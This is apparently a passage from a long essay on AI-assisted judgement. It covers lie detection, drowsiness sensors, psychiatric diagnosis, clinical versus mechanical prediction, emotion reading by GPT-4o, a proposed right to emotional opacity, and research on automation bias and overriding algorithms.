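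Courts have still given considerable weight to demeanour, meaning how a witness looks and sounds. Slaw's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Demeanour Evidence* traces the dispute in Canada. The Ontario Court of Appeal has called demeanour alone "a notoriously unreliable predictor" of whether evidence is accurate, and has warned that culture, stereotypes and the pressure of a courtroom affect what judges see. But when Canada's Supreme Court considered whether a witness could testify in a niqab, it held that seeing the face was too deeply rooted in criminal justice to set aside without compelling evidence, although it had heard no expert evidence on the question. In 1987 the same court had excluded the polygraph, mainly to protect the role of judges and juries and not because of the device's errors, but it did not show that human judgement of credibility was any more accurate.

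Developers of newer systems hope that cameras and algorithms can find patterns that people miss. iBorderCtrl, a European Union research project with a grant of 4.5 million euros, tested such a system on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. Its lie detector came from Silent Talker, a British program that tracks about 40 features of a person's face and posture, from the speed of a blink to the angle of the head. The early tests used a staged theft, and a volunteer who pretends to have stolen something has far less to fear than a real smuggler or an honest traveller who may be refused entry. The tests also used constant lighting, and the program failed if people wore glasses. For a 2018 paper, researchers trained it on 32 people, none of them black or Hispanic. The European Commission first called iBorderCtrl a "success story" but later described it as purely a research project.

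TruthOrLie.ai now sells a similar idea to lawyers. The company trained its software on videos of known cases of lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025). The software looks for the same cues in the face, voice and speech of someone giving a deposition, which is sworn testimony before a trial. The company's demonstration includes an old interview in which the baseball player Alex Rodriguez denies taking performance-enhancing drugs, which he later admitted taking. But flagging a lie that is already known doesn't show how often the software wrongly flags true denials.

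*LegalEye* (2025), a research system for court videos, has some of the highest published accuracy figures, but the researchers used verdicts to decide who was lying. A model could therefore get a high score by learning what kind of person juries convict. The researchers labelled clips of convicted speakers deceptive even when the speakers were talking about something unrelated to the case. Under this rule, a clip of Mervilus truthfully denying the robbery would have counted as a lie after his first trial and as the truth after his second.

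| Who or what judges | Accuracy | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People without special methods | About 54% | A figure that Bloomberg Government takes from one study |
| People using structured methods | About 70% | Several methods of interviewing or scoring statements, which Loconte and colleagues review |
| Silent Talker (face and posture) | Up to 80% | Staged theft, constant lighting |
| EyeDetect (pupil size) | About 85% | Samples of up to 150 people, mostly from one laboratory |
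| TruthOrLie.ai (face, voice and speech) | "Over 70%" | The company's own tests |
| *LegalEye* (face, voice and words) | 97% in English, 85% in Spanish, 86% in Tagalog | Short court and interview clips, labelled by verdict |
| Software reading transcripts | 69–77% | Interviews with unexpected questions; laypeople scored 55% and experts 59% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, since each test used different people and different lies. The comparison on transcripts is more useful because people and software did the same task, and the software did better. But Loconte and colleagues say that such systems have ranged in accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent and generalise poorly to new subjects. A program trained on invented hotel reviews, for example, may not recognise a false alibi.

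So people should not decide whether someone is lying from a sensor reading or an impression of their manner. It is better to check what the person says. In one of the structured methods in the table, the interviewer chooses when to reveal evidence so that a liar may contradict it. Another company, Wexler.ai, sells lawyers software that compares testimony with the case documents and flags possible contradictions. A lawyer can check a flagged contradiction by reading the document, but there is no such way to check a score based on blinking.

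### Drowsy drivers

The case for using a sensor is stronger for drowsy driving, partly because people are poor judges of how much tiredness has slowed them down. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues limited some volunteers to six hours or less in bed each night for two weeks. These volunteers' performance kept getting worse, until some did as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep, but they rated themselves only slightly sleepier. They may have been right about how sleepy they felt, which is where first-person authority is strongest, but they were wrong about how well they could still perform.

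To detect drowsiness, an infrared camera in front of the driver can track how far the eyelids are open. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time, usually over a minute or more, in which the lids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. Slow closures raise it much more than ordinary blinks do. Sensors can also track steering, because an alert driver constantly makes small corrections, while a drowsy one tends to let the car drift and then turn the wheel sharply. Some cars also measure how much they weave within the lane.

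In a laboratory experiment for the US Department of Transportation in the 1990s, David Dinges and colleagues kept volunteers awake for 42 hours and regularly tested how fast they reacted to a signal. PERCLOS tracked their late or missed reactions more closely than the blink, head-position and EEG measures also tested. But trained observers scored the eyelids from video, so the result is better evidence for the measure than for any particular car's camera. Sunglasses can hide the eyes, and a driver can stop paying attention with his eyes open. PERCLOS is also an average over time, so it is better at showing that a driver is at risk than at predicting the moment he will nod off.

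Steering is less direct evidence, since wind, bends in the road or a glance at a phone can also change it. It may provide no evidence if the car is steering itself. If a passenger sees the driver's head drop, the driver should stop even if neither system has given a warning.

A false alarm usually annoys the driver for a few seconds or leads to an unnecessary coffee break. A missed lapse can be much more serious, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres in three seconds. The driver should therefore take a warning seriously even if he feels fine. False alarms do more harm if there are so many that drivers ignore them, or if an employer treats every alarm as misconduct.

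### Four differences between the cases

Four features explain why the same kind of technology deserves more trust in some of these cases than in others.

| | Covert awareness | Lies | Drowsiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an independent check on the truth? | Partly: other tests, and what some patients say after recovery | Rarely, outside staged experiments | Yes: reaction times and drifting out of lane |
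| Which error is worse? | Usually missing an aware patient | Often accusing an honest person | Missing a drowsy driver |
| Who bears the cost? | The patient and family | The subject if the accusation is false, others if a lie succeeds | The driver and other road users |
| Can the subject contest the reading? | No, though relatives can ask for another test | Only by other evidence, and only if they know of the reading | Yes, if it is only a warning |

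The direction of the worse error determines how probable a state has to be before someone acts on it. Let p be the probability that the state is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. If acting prevents the harm, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Acting is better when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a driver's lapse is 99 times as bad as causing a needless rest stop, a warning makes sense once the chance of a lapse exceeds 1 per cent. If accusing an honest witness is nine times as bad as believing a liar, an accusation makes sense only once the chance of a lie exceeds 90 per cent. These weights are invented, but they show why a reading can be good enough to trigger a dashboard light yet too weak to support an accusation. For the same reason, a flag from the wristband could justify giving the nurse's patient a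 questionnaire but not a diagnosis.

The formula only helps if someone knows p, and finding p requires an independent check on the truth. Drowsiness researchers can count how often a high PERCLOS comes before a late reaction. But when border guards believe a traveller, they usually cannot find out later whether that traveller was lying, so they have no good way to turn a lie detector's score into a probability.

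The formula also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. A border agency is blamed when it lets a smuggler through, but when it falsely accuses an honest traveller, it is the traveller who misses a flight or suffers something worse. If the agency sets the threshold by considering only the harm to itself, it will accuse too many people. A driver deciding whether to stop for a rest has less reason to make this mistake, because he is the one who loses time to a needless stop and he may be hurt in a crash.

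That driver is both the subject and the reviewer, so he can reject a warning on the spot, but not if the car stops by itself. A patient who is aware but tested negative can't object, which is a reason for doctors to repeat the test, with a threshold adjusted for the extra attempts. A suspect can object, but someone who already believes the machine is unlikely to believe his denial. He needs to know that there was a reading, what produced it and how well the system has done in tests on people in his position. Jonathan Sherman, a lawyer who has used TruthOrLie.ai to prepare witnesses, told Bloomberg Government that he would inform opposing counsel and offer them the tool as well. That would at least let both sides see how it works, but sharing an unreliable score wouldn't help them determine who lied.

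## Whether an accurate system could take the human assessor's place

A driver who gets a drowsiness warning usually still decides for himself whether to stop. A clinic could go further and let a wristband do a nurse's job. To replace the nurse fully, the system would have to answer the same question at least as well, in the same setting, and perform his other functions. The nurse decides whether this patient should see a psychiatrist, and software answers a slightly different question when it compares her data with those of depressed people. He also explains the referral, notices that she has lost weight, and is someone she can ring on a bad day. A vendor who proves that the band is as accurate as the nurse has not shown that it can do all this.

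Vendors often offer systems for assistance, second reading or screening rather than replacement. In assistance, the system gives the nurse information, and he still makes the assessment. In second reading, the nurse and the system assess the case separately, and someone reviews it if they disagree. In screening, the system's result determines who gets a human assessment. For the people it clears, screening amounts to replacement, because nobody else assesses them. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the band cleared 27 who were depressed. If the clinic used it for screening, none of those 27 would see the nurse about their depression.

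"At least as well" also depends on which human the system has to match, and clinicians are less consistent than their patients might hope.

### How often clinicians agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two assessments with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the share of people on whom the two assessments agree, and c is the share on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each assessment gives each diagnosis. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

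Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through the same structured interview twice. For social anxiety disorder, the two results matched for 80 per cent of people. But only 8 people received the diagnosis at one interview and 12 at the other, and random diagnoses at those rates would match in 72 per cent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for these chance matches, is therefore (0.80 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.29. For major depression, the results matched for 90 per cent of people, and kappa was 0.77.

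Clinicians working in their usual way did much worse on depression. In the American Psychiatric Association's field trials for the DSM-5, the current edition of its diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* gives the kappa for major depression as 0.28, a level described as "questionable". If each clinician diagnosed depression in a third of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that when one made the diagnosis, the other agreed only about 52 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients felt better by the second interview or told the second clinician less.

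Raters agree much more when they use structured interviews, which largely fix the questions and their order. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a meta-analysis that found kappas between 0.61 and 0.81 for one such interview, the SCID. But raters in such studies often score the same conversation, so differences in what a patient says from one day to the next can't lower their agreement.

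Agreement also doesn't show that a result is right. *Navigating young minds* compared a structured interview for young people in Greece with clinicians' diagnoses. Agreement was good for most disorders, but the interview found every disorder more often than the clinicians did. Either the clinicians were missing cases or the interview was finding too many, and kappa, the measure of agreement, can't show which.

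A buyer should therefore be wary of a developer's claim that software agrees with a psychiatrist as well as a second psychiatrist does. The claim could be true even if the software fails to confirm about half of the psychiatrist's diagnoses. A clinic could probably improve on that standard just by giving its staff a fixed list of questions.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks it over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula combines it, for example by adding a set number of points for each earlier arrest. Meehl found about 20 studies in which both methods used the same information, and the experts never did better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached much the same conclusion in 1989. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and Grove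 and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

Formulas have a real but modest advantage over clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent, with the two roughly tied in the rest. Meehl put the clinicians' share of wins slightly lower, at no more than 5 per cent, in a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

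A simple formula can beat an expert partly because it is consistent. *Clinstix* (Vrieze, 2016) notes that the same data always produce the same answer. An expert who reads a file on Monday and again on Friday may give a poor school record more weight the second time, and if his two predictions differ, they can't both be the best.

Vrieze also points out that this research concerns only what happens after someone has collected the data. The data could include interviewers' ratings and people's descriptions of themselves, so some formulas depended on a human to ask the questions. A formula could take into account that a patient hadn't opened her post for a month only if someone had learned this and entered it. Many of the studies also tested predictions of events that researchers could check later, such as whether a parolee stayed out of jail, which is easier than checking what someone felt.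 Meehl himself accepted that an expert may occasionally know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

For the nurse's clinic, this is better evidence for a scored questionnaire than for a wristband. The clinic could ask every patient the same questions, add up the answers and refer everyone who scores above a set total.

### People and AI reading eyes

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) is a more recent comparison of how well people and a language model name emotions in photographs. It used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which the test-taker sees 36 black-and-white pictures of the area around a person's eyes and chooses one of four words for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, averaged 90 per cent over 100 runs, compared with 71 per cent in existing results from 17,680 people. On a newer test with colour photographs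 of a more diverse group, the model scored 83 per cent and people scored 62 per cent.

Akben and colleagues also report that the model beat even highly skilled people. This claim needs checking, because their percentiles for the older test put the model's weakest runs at about 77 per cent, but the lowest score they list for any run is 84 per cent.

They then formed groups of 5 to 90 members and took each group's most common answer as its decision, with no discussion among members. On the older test, the estimated accuracy was 99.8 per cent for groups of people, 95.9 per cent for groups of GPT-4o runs, and 99.9 per cent for mixed groups that were about nine-tenths human. The ranking was the same on the newer test, at 96.0, 92.4 and 97.1 per cent respectively. Voting makes groups of people more accurate because they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, whereas runs of the same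 model tend to repeat the same ones.

However, the answer key does not record what the people in the pictures felt. The older test uses magazine photographs, each paired with a word that the test's creators proposed and most of a small panel of judges accepted. The "correct" answer is therefore roughly the popular one. A large group's most common choice will almost always match it, so the way the test was made nearly guarantees the near-perfect group score.

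GPT-4o's score of 90 per cent is more informative, but it shows only that the model predicts the popular answer better than most individuals do. Its instructions asked what the pictured person "is experiencing", which the test cannot score. A fashion model may have been bored even if everyone who sees her picture chooses "flirtatious". A system like this might replace a panel that judges how a face looks to strangers, but it has not yet been shown that it could replace someone who has to find out how a person feels.

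### If the readings were perfect

Suppose a system is always right about a person's inner state, and everyone knows it. Objections about error would no longer apply, but some arguments for keeping a human assessor might still hold.

One argument is that a score cannot replace an assessor who explains the decision, because anyone who decides against a person owes her reasons that she can understand and dispute, and a score is not a reason. An opinion piece in Irish Tech News similarly calls for adverse findings to be disclosed, tested and open to challenge, as they would be in a hearing. Its author has an eye condition that can affect how the face settles and how long a gaze lasts, and worries about how an algorithm would label these effects. A perfectly accurate system would remove this particular worry, because it would never mistake the condition for an emotion.

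Human assessors are not very good at giving reasons either. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, a psychiatrist may be wrong about why she made a choice, and her explanation may be tidier than the judgement behind it. A points formula at least shows exactly which factors counted.

But besides exposing mistakes, reasons show whether the decision-maker asked a fair question. Even if software correctly labeled the job candidate nervous, she could object just as validly that nerves have nothing to do with the job. Her objection is to the employer, though, who could answer it without a human having judged how nervous she was.

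The need for accountability also doesn't show that a person must do the judging. Software can't take questions, admit fault or, if necessary, lose a licence, but the organisation using it can answer for the result. Hospitals already do this when a machine measures the haemoglobin in a patient's blood, without having a nurse estimate it by eye.

A defender could reply that someone who never assesses patients will be blamed for a process he doesn't understand. That is a serious problem if the system is imperfect, because he might not notice its errors. If the system is perfect, the remaining wrongs are things like sending a patient's result to her employer, and a manager can take responsibility for that even if he couldn't diagnose depression himself.

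### Being understood by a person

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a philosophical paper on medical AI, argues that an assessor has to understand patients from the inside. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Good diagnosis and treatment depend on what matters to the particular patient.
2. To grasp this properly, an assessor needs empathy, which means imagining the patient's point of view and feeling something close to what she feels.
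3. Empathy with humans requires first-person experience of human interests.
4. Medical AI has no such experience.
5. Physicians should therefore not hand over diagnosis and the choice of treatment to it.

The paper applies this to choosing which possibilities to consider and which to pursue first. For example, if one drug for depression causes drowsiness and another causes weight gain, the first may be worse for a lorry driver and the second for a ballet dancer. The paper still accepts narrow medical AI tools that physicians supervise closely, and calls for the algorithms to be as transparent as possible.

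Much of this argument no longer applies if the readings are perfect. A system that accurately measures how much the dancer dreads gaining weight has the information that empathy was supposed to provide, and a clinic could also get that information by asking the dancer. The paper expresses doubt that a system without human experience could interpret such information correctly, but that is a doubt about accuracy, which is already assumed here.

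The remaining argument for a human assessor is that being understood by a person is valuable in itself. The widow who cries most days may want whoever hears about her husband to know what losing someone is like. A condolence letter from a machine could contain all the right words and still disappoint her. Some patients may not want this from an assessor; someone renewing a prescription may prefer a short form. But the widow loses something if nobody listens, and greater accuracy doesn't make up for it.

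Human empathy is also uneven. The paper cites the psychologist Martin Hoffman and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argue that people empathise more readily with family, friends and those who resemble them. It answers with Kant, who held that people have a duty to correct for this partiality by seeking out the poor, the sick and the imprisoned. That is a good answer about what clinicians ought to do, but a patient's own clinician may not do it. Jodie's friend presumably meant well, but he misunderstood her pacing until he saw the graph.

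The more serious reply is that many people get a poor human assessment or none. Suppose a psychiatrist has 200 appointments for 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. If she sees 200 people at random, she will meet about 20 of the depressed ones, and the other 80 will get neither a diagnosis nor any understanding. If a perfect system identified them, she could see all 100 twice. The value of being understood is then a reason to let the system diagnose, so that she has more time to listen. But if the clinic plans to buy the system and cancel the appointments, which is a reasonable worry, it is a reason to resist the system.

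### A right to opacity

Better accuracy weakens most objections to these systems, but it strengthens the one made by Bouchagiar (2026), in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*. He is concerned with police who use AI to infer emotions that no human observer could see, and he proposes a human right to opacity. His case can be set out like this:

1. Privacy and human dignity protect a part of inner life that the state may not enter, whatever the public benefit.
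2. Emotions that other people cannot see, including those the person is not conscious of, belong to that part.
3. AI that infers these emotions gives the state access to them.
4. Police should therefore never use such AI, and criminal courts should never admit its results.

An accurate reading reveals what a suspect feels, so a perfect system would intrude most on his privacy. A false reading can still ruin his life, even though it reveals nothing about his feelings. Bouchagiar wants the bans to be unconditional because he expects public-interest exceptions to let the police use these systems again.

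Inoshita mentions earlier proposals for rights over the mind. Bublitz and Merkel argued in 2014 for a right to mental self-determination, and in 2017 Ienca and Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Sensors can measure a suspect's pulse even if he refuses to speak, and *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) connects emotion recognition with an older protection, the right of accused people not to incriminate themselves.

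People also do not always act on what they feel. *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in border and migration control* warns that technologies which attribute intentions to people can blur the line between criminal intent and criminal behaviour. Even a perfectly accurate system would carry this danger, because it could correctly detect that a man is furious enough to hit his brother-in-law, and he might still never do it.

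It is hard to draw a line between visible and hidden emotions, because what is visible depends on who is looking and how closely. A good detective may notice a tremor that most people miss. *Privacy and emotional life*, a chapter of Prégent's thesis, points out that readable emotions help people understand and trust one another, and that people also deliberately adjust what they show. This suggests protecting a person's control over what others learn about her feelings, whether or not an observant person could have guessed them. The patient who agreed to wear the wristband, and can take it off, keeps some of that control.

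An absolute right could also harm the people it is meant to protect. Taken literally, a ban on state access to hidden emotional states might stop a public hospital from using EEG to find out whether an unresponsive patient is distressed. Bouchagiar could avoid this by making the right apply only against law enforcement, where he wants the bans.

An absolute ban is harder to defend when the suspect is innocent. A perfect system could have shown that Emmanuel Mervilus was grieving during his polygraph test, not afraid of being caught. If the court had to exclude that result, the jury would be left with the officer's opinion and its own impression of Mervilus's manner, which is poor evidence. Bouchagiar could let suspects volunteer for the test, but then jurors would wonder why anyone refused, and the right would protect very few people. A defender of the ban has to accept that some innocent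 people would lose their best evidence. For now that loss is small, because no existing system is accurate enough to clear anyone.

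## How advice turns into the decision, and what happens when people resist it

The clinic's rules leave the referral to the nurse, but he could still end up following the score in nearly every case. His freedom to disagree depends on how the software presents the score and what happens to him if he goes against it.

### Four grades of influence

Information alone influences a decision the least. A nurse sees that a patient slept five hours a night and decides for himself what it means. A recommendation adds a suggested action, such as referring her to a psychiatrist. A default takes effect unless he changes it, so the referral goes out on Friday if he does nothing. A presumption stands until he rebuts it in writing, and a supervisor may read what he wrote.

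A system's place among these grades depends on what a reviewer must do or risk to disagree with it. For each grade, a clinic could measure how much the output matters by comparing decisions made with and without it.

| Grade | In the clinic | What disagreeing costs the nurse | How to test whether the output changes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Two weeks of sleep and pulse data | Nothing, since the data propose no action | Hide the data for some patients and compare referral rates |
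| Recommendation | "Refer to psychiatry" | Some unease, perhaps an awkward question later | Have him note his own choice before he sees the advice |
| Default | A referral that goes out unless he cancels it | A few clicks, and remembering to make them | Reverse the default for some patients |
| Presumption | A referral he can stop only with written reasons | Time, and his name on the file | Drop the writing requirement for some patients |

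Even short rebuttals take a lot of time when there are many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the band flagged 153 who were not depressed. If each written rebuttal takes ten minutes, stopping all 153 needless referrals takes more than 25 hours, while letting them through takes no time.

Advice that is harder to overrule doesn't always have more effect on the decision. A presumption in favor of referral changes nothing if the nurse would have referred the patient anyway, while plain information can decide a case if the nurse has little else to go on. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The screens offered eight kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, or a recommended plan.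 Different kinds influenced the physicians in different ways, such as making them consider an alternative or helping them resolve a contradiction. A vendor therefore can't show that a product doesn't influence decisions just by pointing out that it makes no recommendations.

Responsibility can also stay with the reviewer after most of the power has gone. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 heart specialists and 20 patients about a program meant to rule out heart disease. Ten of the specialists thought that the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. But one of them added that if a rule required one action for scores above 6 and another for scores below, it would tie the cardiologist's hands, and the cardiologist would arguably no longer be responsible. Gaube, Langer and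 colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the general problem as an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. (The law has its own tests for when a machine has in effect made the decision.)

### What pushes a reviewer towards the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In an error of commission, a nurse refers a patient because the software flagged her, although what she told him suggests she doesn't need a referral. In an error of omission, he asks no questions about mood because the software flagged nothing. Experiments often measure only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?*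 (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limitation in its own design. For a screening tool, omission may be the bigger danger, since a cleared patient triggers no alert.

People follow bad advice from other people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as human or AI. Some of what is called automation bias is therefore ordinary deference, which would remain a problem if a clinic replaced its software with a confident colleague.

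It also matters whether a reviewer sees the score before or after forming a view. A nurse who sees 0.74 before he meets the patient may listen for signs of depression. If he forms his own view first, he can compare the score with it. But even a reviewer who decides first can be influenced. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed their rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A change in confidence alone doesn't show in the decisions, but a nurse who has become surer of himself may skip the question that would have shown him he was wrong.

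Time pressure may make the mistakes people make by following AI advice larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. This was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so about 7 per cent of all assessments went from right to wrong. That rate was about the same under time pressure, but performance after such errors was worse. Because there were only 38 such cases, the paper describes these results without testing them statistically.

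Managers add another pressure when they track override rates. They can easily count how often a nurse departs from the software, but not how often the nurse was right to. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, used the override rate as their main measure of acceptance and report reducing it from about 88 to 33 per cent of 6,689 heart cases. The study counted overrides with a formula, not from clinicians' decisions. The formula scored each AI diagnosis on its length, its similarity to the diagnosis on record and the model's stated confidence, and a low score counted as an override. The researchers lowered the rate by adjusting the scoring and refining the model. A clinic that rewarded low override rates could see the same fall just because its staff agreed with the software more often.

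Fear of blame has a similar effect. If the nurse follows a wrong flag, he did what the software advised, but if he overrules a flag and the patient later harms herself, the file shows that he had a warning. Suppose a missed depression would be nine times as bad for him, in reprimands and sleepless nights, as a needless referral. By the earlier rule for when to act, he will refer anyone whose chance of depression is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. He would have based that threshold on the consequences for himself, though it might also be sensible for the patients.

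### How often people follow wrong advice

The simplest measure of automation bias is how often people agree with a wrong output, but it exaggerates the machine's influence because people make many of the same mistakes by themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) addresses this problem well by hiding an AI assistant's suggestions from doctors in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant listened and suggested diagnoses in all of them, whether or not the doctor could see the suggestions.

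When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. The hidden suggestions probably matched so often because doctor and assistant were relying on the same conversation, which the doctor had steered. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Doctors did better overall with the assistant, naming a correct diagnosis in their top three in about 75 per cent of consultations, compared with 62 per cent without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

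*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists gave 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologists' answer matched its wrong output in 93 (78 per cent). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 had changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so the rate of agreement greatly overstates how often pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis to follow the AI.

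Those 12 are a tiny share of 5,264, mainly because the AI was so rarely wrong. The small share doesn't show that the pathologists were good at catching its errors. Unaided, they had been wrong in at least 81 of the 120 cases and so right in at most 39. They therefore lost at least 31 per cent (12 ÷ 39) of their right answers. The same habits would have done far more harm with an AI that was wrong much more often.

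Bad advice can still mislead people who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors who got unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, which would mean about 28 points on the three altered cases if the whole gap came from them.

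However, the trial had no group without advice, so its results cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The same limitation applies to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, in which trainee radiologists chose the correct next step in 84 per cent of breast-imaging cases when the AI estimate was correct and 67 per cent when it was wrong. Early-stage trainees lost the most accuracy.

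The largest drop comes from an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers had made up the suggestions.

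Another experiment from 2023 did include a condition without advice. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. They made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with it. Automation bias accounted for 132 of those 290 errors, or 45.5 per cent, but that share is high because the AI had removed most of the other errors.

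| | Share of all diagnoses | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 96% |

A wrong AI diagnosis lowered the clinicians' accuracy by ten points. The figure of 132 errors is larger because it counts every change from right to wrong, and people sometimes change their minds between two readings anyway. In about 60 cases, the clinicians went from wrong to right while the AI was wrong, and its diagnosis can hardly have given them the answer.

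None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious. Asking the nurse whether the wristband influences him is therefore not a good way to find out.

The table also shows why the same amount of deference can be helpful with one system and harmful with another. If a is the share of outputs that are right, G the accuracy people gain from a right output and L the accuracy they lose from a wrong one, the overall change in accuracy is

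aG − (1 − a)L

For the knee scans this is 0.91 × 11 − 0.09 × 10, a gain of about 9 points. In the earlier example, only 32 per cent of the wristband's flags were right. If the nurse reacted to flags as these clinicians reacted to diagnoses, the change for flagged patients would be 0.32 × 11 − 0.68 × 10, a loss of about 3 points. G and L could be quite different for a depression flag. The nurse would presumably also defer less if he knew the 32 per cent figure, but someone would have to tell him.

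Explaining an AI's predictions has done little to help clinicians when those predictions are biased. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points. When explanations were added, accuracy still fell by about 9 points.

Withholding doubtful outputs may work better. In the knee experiment, the AI made clinicians less accurate when its score was in an uncertain middle range. The researchers calculated that hiding these outputs would have prevented about 42 per cent of the changes from a right answer to a wrong one. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* examines a similar idea, but it also relied on simulated human responses. A clinic could try this cheaply by having the software show "no clear result" for middling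 scores.

Wrong outputs also do harm outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs.

### When people overrule

The best-known field studies of people who overruled an algorithm or a test found that most of them made things worse, so the results above are not enough to show that reviewers should resist more.

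In some parts of the United States, an algorithm recommends whether a judge should release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who could override these recommendations. It found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10 per cent, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

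It is hard to measure how well judges choose when they overrule an algorithm, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, but a judge releases 40 of them, and 8 of the 40 miss their court date. That 20 per cent rate doesn't show whether the judge chose well, because the 60 in jail had no chance to miss court.

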